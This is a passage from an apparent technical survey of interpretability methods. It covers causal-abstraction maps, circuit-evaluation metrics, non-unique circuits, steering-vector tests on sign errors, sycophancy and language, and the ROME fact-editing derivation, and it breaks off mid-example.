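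Intuitively, the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces a different state, so a complicated enough map can compute which inputs the swapped values came from and what the algorithm would answer. It can then select a state that makes the network give that answer. The network does little more than store inputs and produce outputs.

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether gradient descent can learn such maps in practice. In their first task, the network receives four short vectors and has to decide whether "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" are both true or both false. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, its accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggests that the equalities are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps,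 accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

The experiments on the Mary-and-John task used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated later in the sentence and answers with the other one. Only the two largest models learn the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained model contains no learned procedure for choosing names, so the procedure must have come from the map.

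These experiments go further than the theorem in one way, because the untrained models violate its last assumption. But the theorem shows only that a map exists, not that training will find it, and the experiments didn't always find one. An algorithm for the equality task that simply copies the first vector scored around 50% with every map tested, although further experiments suggest that a more powerful map would have succeeded.

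### Which maps to allow

The natural reply is to allow only linear maps. They can't act as a general lookup table, so a high score with one depends more on how the network arranges its information. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason. Sutter and colleagues found some evidence for the restriction when they followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. The most powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

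But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task. Growing evidence also suggests that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss these. Sutter and colleagues say that they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps, and recommend deciding case by case. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma, because a map complex enough to capture what the network represents may also supply what the network lacks.

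The dilemma already affects benchmark results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which one team added non-linear functions to DAS. When the team looked for a city's country in Llama 3.1, its methods averaged 70% accuracy across layers, compared with 58% for DAS. On the carry variable, the one version it submitted did no better than DAS (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that such expressive methods might locate features that aren't in the model, and say more controls are needed.

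Two controls follow from Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The first is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network with the same architecture. If the trained and untrained networks both score 95%, the result is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The second is to test the map on new material. On the Mary-and-John task, Sutter and colleagues' maps generalised well to new sentences that used the same names, but accuracy was low when the training and test names differed, which is how a lookup table would behave.

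Restricting the map doesn't remove every problem, since a linear map that passes both controls can still work through a hidden pathway.

### Judging a circuit

Some explanations take the form of a circuit, which can specify connections as well as components. Researchers judge circuits by three main criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network can't contribute normally.
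- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything that the network uses for the behaviour, including backups.
- **Minimality:** the circuit includes nothing unnecessary.

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality can conflict. In a network where either A or B is enough for the right answer, each alone is faithful and minimal but not complete. The pair is complete but seems to fail the minimality test, because removing one member changes nothing unless the other is also missing.

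Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by patching everything outside it with values from a contrasting input. MIB's score, a ratio like the fractional effect of a patch, is 0 if the resulting logit difference matches that of a network with every component patched, and 1 if it matches that of the intact network.

A faithful circuit may still leave out a second mechanism that can produce the same behaviour. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measure called "kill", the damage done by patching the circuit while the rest of the network can still respond to the change. A kill score of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching all the candidate components. If a circuit has high faithfulness and low kill, it can produce the behaviour, but the network can also produce it without the circuit.

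Even kill can favour the wrong components when others compensate for the ones removed. In the Mary-and-John circuit, removing the backup name movers had a larger effect (0.74) than removing the main ones (0.14), because the backups take over when the main heads are missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held varying sets of later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating. With this change, removing the main heads had a larger effect (1.16) than removing the backups (0.60).

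A circuit can also score well because it contains parts that are necessary for almost every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check for this by patching the same circuit on other tasks and subtracting the average damage from the kill score. For example, if a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 and patching it causes average damage of 0.4 on the other tasks, its net score is 0.5.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between two tasks' circuits by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. At one circuit size in Gemma 2 models, circuits of whole heads and MLP layers found with a common gradient-based method overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 for every pair of tasks. The circuits for Boolean logic and the Mary-and-John task were identical. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, except between two versions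 of the same science test. A circuit made of whole heads and MLP layers may therefore show little about what is special to one task.

### How MIB ranks methods

MIB scores methods for finding circuits across a range of circuit sizes. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. The benchmark then tests a series of circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarises their faithfulness in two numbers. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

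A circuit with 120% faithfulness adds more to CPR than a perfectly faithful one, but it makes CMD worse. CPR therefore suits a search for components that help with a task, while CMD suits explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that work against the right answer. Both scores reward minimality only indirectly, by favouring methods whose small circuits already work well.

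Circuits with randomly chosen connections serve as the matched comparison, and their CMD was between 0.68 and 0.75 across models and tasks. The strongest method overall in the original benchmark, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, found circuits with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22. These circuits are clearly special compared with random ones, but that is a weak test, and passing it doesn't rule out other good circuits.

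Later methods have improved on these scores, but Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. Three teams entered the circuit track of the 2025 competition. One combined the rankings of several methods and achieved the strongest CPR results. Another dropped connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. It did especially well on CMD, where lower is better, scoring 0.02 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, against 0.03 for the gradient method. But the same approach scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where the best older method scored 0.09.

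Two results from 2026 continue the trend. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a method on groups of components instead of scoring each component separately. In a single run without tuning, its circuits beat those released for another recent method on CMD, kill and their net score. The two papers use different methods for comparison, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

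None of these scores measures whether a circuit is the right one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. As a partial substitute, MIB includes a model trained to use a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task and uses AUROC to score how well each method separates that circuit's connections from the rest.

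The results differ from the faithfulness scores. Measuring the exact effect of patching each connection gave the best CMD in GPT-2 (0.02), but it scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of random rankings. A method that only measures the similarity between components' outputs and inputs scored 0.71, the same as the strongest gradient method, although its CMD in GPT-2 was far worse (0.42 against 0.03). These comparisons involve different models, and because exact patching is slow, MIB used fewer examples for it. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the most faithful circuit is the most accurate description.

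### Several circuits for one behaviour

Finding out how many explanations can pass the same test requires trying all of them, which is possible only in tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute even this simple function. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, and returns true if either check passes.

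They tested the two usual orders of work. Starting with the location, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. Starting with the explanation, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms.

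The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

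The explanations disagree less than the figures suggest. The search counted every working circuit separately, even when two differed only by one harmless extra connection. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a circuit can easily match it by chance. Méloux and colleagues reply that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

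They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain one, the whole network has at least 3,209. This is better evidence than the XOR experiment that the problem persists with realistic data, although the layers they searched had at most three neurons each.

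*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families, using questions in ordinary language. It found that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour. The results of zero ablation and of replacement with values from other inputs also disagreed completely for the same neurons, so the choice of intervention can change which explanation passes the test. The paper cites similar findings for circuits in large language models, including a very sparse circuit in which no single connection was indispensable.

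The overlap between rival circuits shows how serious the problem is in a particular case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures this overlap by dividing the number of connections two faithful circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 90, their overlap is 90/110, or 0.82, and they might be variants of one mechanism. If they share only 10, the overlap is 10/190, or 0.05, and calling either one "the circuit" would be misleading.

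Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can do the same with explanations of it, but an auditor who monitors one circuit for signs of danger can't.

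An auditor needs to know why several circuits passed. The network may have two routes to the same output. If so, disabling both should do much more damage than disabling either one alone. Or there may be one route that fits two descriptions. The researcher then needs an intervention for which the two descriptions predict different answers, as the multiple-choice labels do for position and letter.

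## Testing whether a located component gives reliable control

Trained edits at random attention heads gave Wang and Veitch control without showing where truthfulness was, but a claim of control has its own requirements. The intervention has to keep working on inputs that played no part in its design, and its users have to know what else it changes. A test of control has six steps:

1. Choose the component, the direction and the measure of success on one set of cases, then freeze them. A researcher who tries 40 layers at 10 strengths and reports the best of the 400 results on the same cases will owe some of that success to luck.
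2. Vary the strength on new cases, and reverse the sign. If adding a direction makes a behaviour more likely, subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.
3. Repeat the experiment with random directions of equal size, to see how much any disturbance would do.
4. Apply the intervention to cases the model already got right, and count how many it breaks.
5. Let the model write freely, and check that its text is still fluent and still answers the question.
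6. Ask for the same behaviour in the prompt. If that works as well, the located component adds little as a means of control.

### Steering the signs in worked solutions

Agarwal and colleagues carried out most of the first four steps in their study of sign errors, but they only subtracted their direction and report no test of adding it. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B expands the determinant of a 4×4 matrix into four terms and gets the size of each right, but it writes a minus before the third term where the rule requires a plus. The term enters the sum as +120 instead of −120, so the answer is 323 instead of 83. Their second task is integration by parts, where every use of the formula introduces a minus sign.

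They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured the lead, the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. An intervention flips the sign if it moves the lead across zero. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and 2,253 new ones for the causal tests.

Agarwal and colleagues used two readouts to locate the decision. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. The second measures how much each MLP layer's own output adds to the lead, and they used it to choose two late layers to steer in each model.

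The direction they steered along comes straight from the model's output weights. They subtracted the weights for "+" from the weights for "−", adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled the result to length 1. With d for this direction and m for a chosen layer's output, the edit is

m′ = m − α(m·d) d

At α = 1 the edit removes the layer's contribution along d. At α = 3 it reverses that contribution and doubles its size, so a layer that added 2 units towards minus now adds 4 units towards plus. The table shows the results at α = 3 on new cases where the model had wrongly written a minus. Its second column covers all determinant errors with a clear final lead.

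| Model | Errors with a late peak, determinants | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

Across old and new cases, the chosen direction flipped 294 of 923 wrongly written minus signs, while a random direction of equal size flipped one. Stronger edits flipped clearly more signs in every model except Phi-4. Llama's 93% on integrals is uncertain because it comes from 13 of 14 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 99%. Including the cases used to choose the layers lowers it to 21 of 26, or 81%.

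Agarwal and colleagues recorded their predictions and pass marks before scoring the new cases, and 23 of the 29 predictions came true, including one that Phi-4 would hardly respond. Two results, for Llama and Gemma, are less secure than the rest. Llama's steering test on determinants was added later and labelled exploratory. For Gemma, the paper is inconsistent about which layers were frozen. One appendix lists 55 and 58 and states that the main results may use layers identified from the new cases, while another lists 58 and 60.

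### Why Phi-4 resisted

On determinants, the edit lowered Phi-4's lead by 8.8 logits on average, the largest drop among the five models, but Phi-4 had the fewest sign flips. Mistral's lead fell by only 0.7 logits, yet a third of its signs flipped.

Phi-4's leads start much higher than the other models'. In the cases used to choose the layers, its median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one, and most of its leads on integrals were at least 28 logits. Medians were typically 5.5 to 7.5 logits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and 0.5 to 3 in Mistral.

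Of the 15 or so MLP layers that write the sign in Phi-4, the two that the edit changed supplied only 19% of the positive MLP contribution on determinants and 26% on integrals. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the edited layers supply a share s of the lead and nothing else responds. Then

new lead = (1 − αs) × old lead

At α = 3, the lead changes sign only if s is more than a third. In Phi-4, the edited lead was about 0.58 times the original on determinants and 0.51 times on integrals. The formula predicts a larger cut, partly because attention also contributes to the lead, but it correctly predicts that the lead shrinks in proportion and seldom changes sign.

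Agarwal and colleagues give large margins and redundancy as two reasons for Phi-4's resistance. Redundancy probably matters more for this edit, because the edit's size depends on the layer's output. If every layer's contribution doubled, the margin would double, but so would the edit. A large margin would be a bigger obstacle to a steering vector of fixed size. Margin still has some influence here, since the only two errors that flipped among the cases used to choose the layers were the two with the smallest margins.

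Much stronger edits can flip Phi-4's signs. At α = 12, editing layer 37 flipped the sign in 12 of 57 determinant errors, and editing layer 39 flipped it in 29 of 40 integral errors. Agarwal and colleagues also tried setting the strength for each case from its own measured response, which is not possible in ordinary use. This flipped the sign in 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integral errors.

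They suggest that the type of layer predicts whether steering will work. Some layers push towards a minus sign regardless of which sign is correct, and subtraction should work well on these. Others strengthen whichever sign is already ahead, and these should resist steering. However, layer 79 in Llama is the clearest example of the second type, yet Llama had the highest flip rate on integrals. The idea needs testing on models that weren't used to develop it.

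### Moving minus signs without correcting errors

The same edit also changed signs that were right. These are the results for Llama on determinants, again at α = 3:

| Sign the model wrote | Was it right? | Changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Minus | No | 42 of 121 (35%) |
| Minus | Yes | 131 of 138 (95%) |
| Plus | No | 29 of 68 (43%) |
| Plus | Yes | 0 of 72 (0%) |

The edit changed correct minus signs far more often than wrong ones. In nine of the 42 flips in the first row, the replayed model already leaned towards the right sign, and the edit switched it to the wrong one. Applying the edit to 100 of Llama's minus signs, half of them wrong, would correct about 14 and break about 47.

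This follows from how Agarwal and colleagues built the direction, as the difference between the output weights for two symbols, which doesn't distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. Replacing a layer's output in an error run with its average output from correct runs, matched for the sign, also repaired almost nothing. They conclude that the direction represents only "this answer is minus". A user would therefore need another way to find out which signs were wrong, and attempts to correct answers in other tasks also require knowing which answers are wrong.

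The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. Agarwal and colleagues take the fact that none of the 72 correct plus signs changed as a sign that the edit spares plus signs. But the edit reverses whatever a layer contributes, so where layer 79 was supporting a plus, the edit makes it support a minus. This is probably why 29 of the 68 wrong plus signs changed. On correct plus signs, layer 79 added an average of 3.4 logits to the lead, so an edit at α = 3 should have reduced the lead by about 10 logits. These signs may have stayed plus only because their leads were large. The claim that the edit spares plus signs fits Qwen better. None of its 104 wrong plus signs on determinants flipped, and their average lead grew by 2.4 logits.

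### What the study shows about localisation

The localisation score in this study is the share of errors whose lead peaks in the last quarter of the network. It measures how late the decision appears, and a decision can appear late even if many components produce it. Phi-4 has the highest score of the five models and also the most widely spread mechanism.

Ablation gives a stricter test. Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign component from five selected layers at once and compared the result with 40 random sets of five layers. On determinants, this lowered the lead by 4.3 logits in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen, compared with 0.7 and 0.4 for the random sets. In Phi-4 it lowered the lead by 0.2 logits, compared with 2.7 for the random sets, so the readouts did not identify a set of layers that Phi-4 particularly depends on. Phi-4 is therefore an example of a clear readout pointing to layers that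 give almost no control, rather than of a causally confirmed mechanism that resists control.

Ablation did not predict the effect of steering either. In Mistral, removing the selected layers lowered the lead by about 0.3 logits on each task, little more than removing the random sets did, but steering flipped 34% of the errors on one task and 70% on the other.

One clear failure refutes the claim that localisation by readout guarantees control, but it doesn't show that localisation is useless for choosing where to steer. All ten combinations of model and task score between 70% and 100%, so even a strong relationship between localisation and control would be hard to detect. For determinants, the correlation between the second and third columns of the first table is about −0.5, or about −0.2 without Phi-4, but with only five models neither is much evidence either way. A better experiment would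 also steer at poorly located sites, using changes of equal size, and test whether steering works better at well-located ones.

The outcome is also a single token in a replayed solution. Agarwal and colleagues tried letting the models finish their solutions after the edit, but couldn't score these solutions at scale because at high strength they often ended without a readable answer. They report no comparison between the edit and a prompt such as "check every sign".

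### What a random direction can rule out

One flip in 923 shows little more than that a general disturbance of that size hardly ever changes the sign. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so an edit along it barely changes the difference between the logits of "−" and "+". Agarwal and colleagues also edited layers in the middle of the network and saw almost no effect. However, the size of each edit is proportional to what the layer writes along d. If a middle layer writes little along d, its edit is small, and the comparison isn't between edits of equal size.

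Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a stricter comparison in *SteerCheck*. They adjusted the length of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Matching the lengths alone would not ensure this, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently.

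Their main test used a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less ready to agree with a user's mistake. The direction was the average difference between the model's states on paired examples. It moved the model's preference for the better answer by 4.23 logits on average, and reversing it moved the preference by −3.90. They compared it with three families of 320 directions:

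| Comparison directions | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions along which states vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from the same examples, with the two members of each pair swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The chosen direction had a larger effect than every random direction, though some random directions had more than half its effect. Against the third family, it narrowly missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance (p = 0.016, threshold 0.01). This result is hard to interpret because swapping examples does not fully remove the original direction. If most pairs differ along roughly the same line, random swaps will often reproduce that line. A quarter of the rebuilt directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, where 1 means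 identical and 0 means perpendicular. The four with a larger effect than the original had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close copies of it.

The average also obscures failures on individual questions. Steering moved the preference 1.5 logits or more in the wrong direction on at least 7 of the 128 questions. The shift in preference carried over to independent data in Qwen, but a gain in accuracy did not carry over for any combination of model and layer that Luo and colleagues had selected.

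### Information that can be read but does not steer

The edit changed the lead by a large amount, but Phi-4's answers stayed the same. In *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), a direction that reliably distinguished two kinds of prompt had no consistent effect on the behaviour.

Walsh and Barkett studied a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk when they are losing but have not yet closed their position (a paper loss), and less once they have settled the loss (a realised loss). They computed the average difference between Gemma 3 4B's states at layer 18 on "realised" and "paper" prompts, using 756 matched pairs, and kept this direction fixed. It separated the two kinds of prompt on held-out pairs, including new ones written by another language model.

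They then added the direction while the model read 648 prompts that asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at all four positive strengths and at the one negative strength they tried. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at the positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs at the negative one, where it should have fallen. This fits the model's unsteered answers, in which a larger difference along the direction within a matched pair did not go with a larger difference in the bet (a correlation of 0.07).

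A separate check suggests that the direction has some effect. When the researchers asked the model to label each scenario as realised or paper, adding the direction raised the share labelled realised from 14% to 20%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12%. Without steering, the model's labels were right only 52% of the time, close to chance. The researchers could therefore read information from the model's states that the model hardly used, even when they asked for it directly. This check is only suggestive, because some prompts contained the instructions twice and the direction came from a larger set of examples.

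The null result comes from one small model, one layer and one token position. About a third of the answers at the negative strength did not contain exactly two numbers, which makes small changes harder to detect. A model may also favour a few round numbers so strongly that modest steering doesn't change its answer, as with Phi-4's signs. Measuring the probabilities of different bets would show whether the direction had a consistent effect too small to change the final number. The experiment shows that accurate readout on new prompts is not enough to predict control, at least with a simple steering vector at the same layer.

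### Changing the language of an answer

Steering has worked much better for controlling the language a model writes in. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, collected the states of seven models on parallel sentences in two languages. At each layer, he found the main directions along which the states varied and chose the one that best separated the languages. He then steered the models along that direction while they answered prompts from a different collection of texts.

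In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English towards Chinese at layer 18 produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal size. Steering the other way cut the Chinese share to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for a random direction. In each of the four larger models tested, at least one combination of layer and strength gave complete control in both directions.

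Luo and colleagues used English-to-French steering to check that a direction could pass their stricter test, and it did in both models they tried, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, at least 487 of 512 items moved by 7 logits or more in the intended direction, so the result did not depend on a favourable average. However, the passes would disappear if the test's statistical assumptions were loosened slightly.

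It is hard to guess which layers and strengths will work. Srivastav counted an output as successful if it was at least 80% in the target language and not too repetitive. Across all layers and strengths, only 7% to 29% of outputs succeeded when steering from English to Chinese, depending on the model. Towards English, 35% to 83% did. The best layers differed between models, language pairs and directions. He derived the axes from separate texts but found the good layers and strengths on the evaluation prompts themselves, so the near-perfect figures show what is possible more than what a user should expect on the first try.

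He measured the cost on 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a science test for schoolchildren:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Answers with a valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering would rank first if a researcher measured only the language, but it produced no usable answers. Moderate steering lost accuracy mainly by breaking the answer format, since 92.5% of its validly formatted answers were correct. Its overall accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 85.5% for prompting, a difference that could be due to chance.

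Strong steering in late layers failed in some way in all 20 of the model and direction combinations that Srivastav tested at every layer. Typically, the text became repetitive when steering was applied from about three quarters of the way through the network. In the sign-error study, the decision also appears at about this depth, and Agarwal and colleagues intervened there. The layer where a behaviour is easiest to read may therefore be a poor place to steer it strongly. Their edit changed only one token, which may be much safer than steering a whole answer, but they had trouble scoring complete solutions, so this still needs checking.

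### Predicting when a steering vector will work

Early enthusiasm for steering vectors rested largely on their average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the same vector can have the intended effect on some inputs and a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its history of the method. More recent work tries to explain and predict this variation.

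Part of the variation comes from how researchers build the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from different states, such as the state at the last token of the prompt or the average state over the answer. Across three models, average success was 48% with the first and 20% with the second, even after choosing the best layers and strength for each. A failed steering experiment may therefore be due more to how the researcher built the vector than to the chosen layer.

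*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped failures by their geometry. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the task, the prompt's state pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the network was so sensitive to small changes that steering had almost no directed effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for warning signs before any steering, on the hypothesis that a vector is more reliable if the two sets of states used to build it are well separated. Separation alone can't be enough to make a vector reliable, because Walsh and Barkett's two kinds of prompt also separated clearly.

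### Comparing steering with a prompt

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering because it needs no access to the model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares the two on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting beat every existing steering method, and fine-tuning came second. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the text expresses a requested concept, how fluent it is and whether it still answers the question, so a method that inserts the concept but ruins the text scores poorly.

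Prompting scored much higher than steering, with 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.08 on the larger one. Steering with the average difference between two sets of states scored 0.18 and 0.32, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.15 and 0.19. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well sparse autoencoders can steer. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. But in the original results LoRA scored 0.60 on the larger model, well below prompting, so their result doesn't change the main ranking.

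Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found a likely reason for the gap. They compared a model's internal states with and without a steering prompt and saw that the prompt changes the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Standard steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

new state = old state + α × λ(old state) × v

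The function λ is a small trained probe that outputs zero where no push is needed. Heyman and Vandeputte trained λ and v to reproduce the effect of successful prompts. They tested them on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up), adjusting the strength until the text was as coherent as it was with prompting. The table shows how strongly the trait appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100:

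| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Separate strength for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Separate strength for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The version that acts on all layers also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.87 and 1.12, though on the smaller model part of that gain came with a loss of relevance to the question. So prompting no longer beats every steering method. But the best single-layer method in Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison scored only 0.62 and 0.90, still below prompting. The steering method that overtook prompting changes every layer and is trained to coordinate those changes, so its success gives little support to the idea that control depends mainly on finding the right place.

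Prompting and steering can also work together. In Srivastav's experiments on switching from English to Chinese, prompting succeeded in 83% of cases, steering in 90% and the combination in 95%. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about answer format. Adding a single-layer version of their method to the prompt raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 61.8% to 85.5%, but the coherence of its text fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. On Gemma 2 9B, the same combination raised success from 85.7% to 93.1%, and coherence hardly changed.

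## Editing a stored fact

A steering vector changes the output only while someone is adding it. To permanently change what a model says about the Space Needle, a researcher has to change the weights. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. It starts with a claim about which weights hold the fact, then adds a theory of how a layer stores facts and a formula for overwriting one.

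### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of ten adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 of those points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then restored the whole state at that token but held its later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer still worked about as well as before. This suggests that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add something the answer depends on. They proposed that these layers recall the subject's properties, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant one to the end of the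 prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

In an MLP layer, a weight matrix W multiplies the list of neuron activations, k, to produce the layer's output, Wk. ROME treats k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. The key for "Space Needle" is k at the name's last token, averaged over 50 short texts that end with the name. ROME uses gradient descent to find the new value, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".

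When the question comes after the name, as in "The Space Needle is in", the model computes the key before it has read the question. It therefore computes the same key when the prompt asks who designed the tower. The penalty is there so that the new value changes the tower's location to Paris without changing its architect.

### Deriving the update

Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys the layer already stores, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that W is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². The editor wants a new matrix W + D that returns the value v\* for the key k\*. The change therefore has to satisfy

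D k\* = r, where r = v\* − W k\*

Many matrices satisfy this. ROME picks the one that disturbs the stored values least. Because W is already the best fit, the new squared error equals the old error plus ‖DK‖², so the task is to minimise ‖DK‖² subject to the constraint. Write C for KKᵀ, which records how strongly the entries of the keys vary together. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, setting the derivative to zero gives

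D C = Λ k\*ᵀ, so D = Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint gives Λ = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and the full update is

new W = W + r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

A rank-one edit adds a matrix formed by multiplying a single column by a single row. This leaves a recognisable mark, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by s × r, where

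s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the edited key, s is 1. For the rest, it depends on how much they overlap with the edited key.

Suppose each key and each value has two numbers. The first number of a value pushes the answer towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". The layer stores three subjects, and W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). For the Space Needle, k\* = (1, 0), the current value is (1, 0) and the new value should be (0, 1), so r = (−1, 1). The three keys in the table below give a C with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then C⁻¹k\* = (2/3, −1/3), k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 2/3, and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

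| Subject | Key | Value before | s | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |

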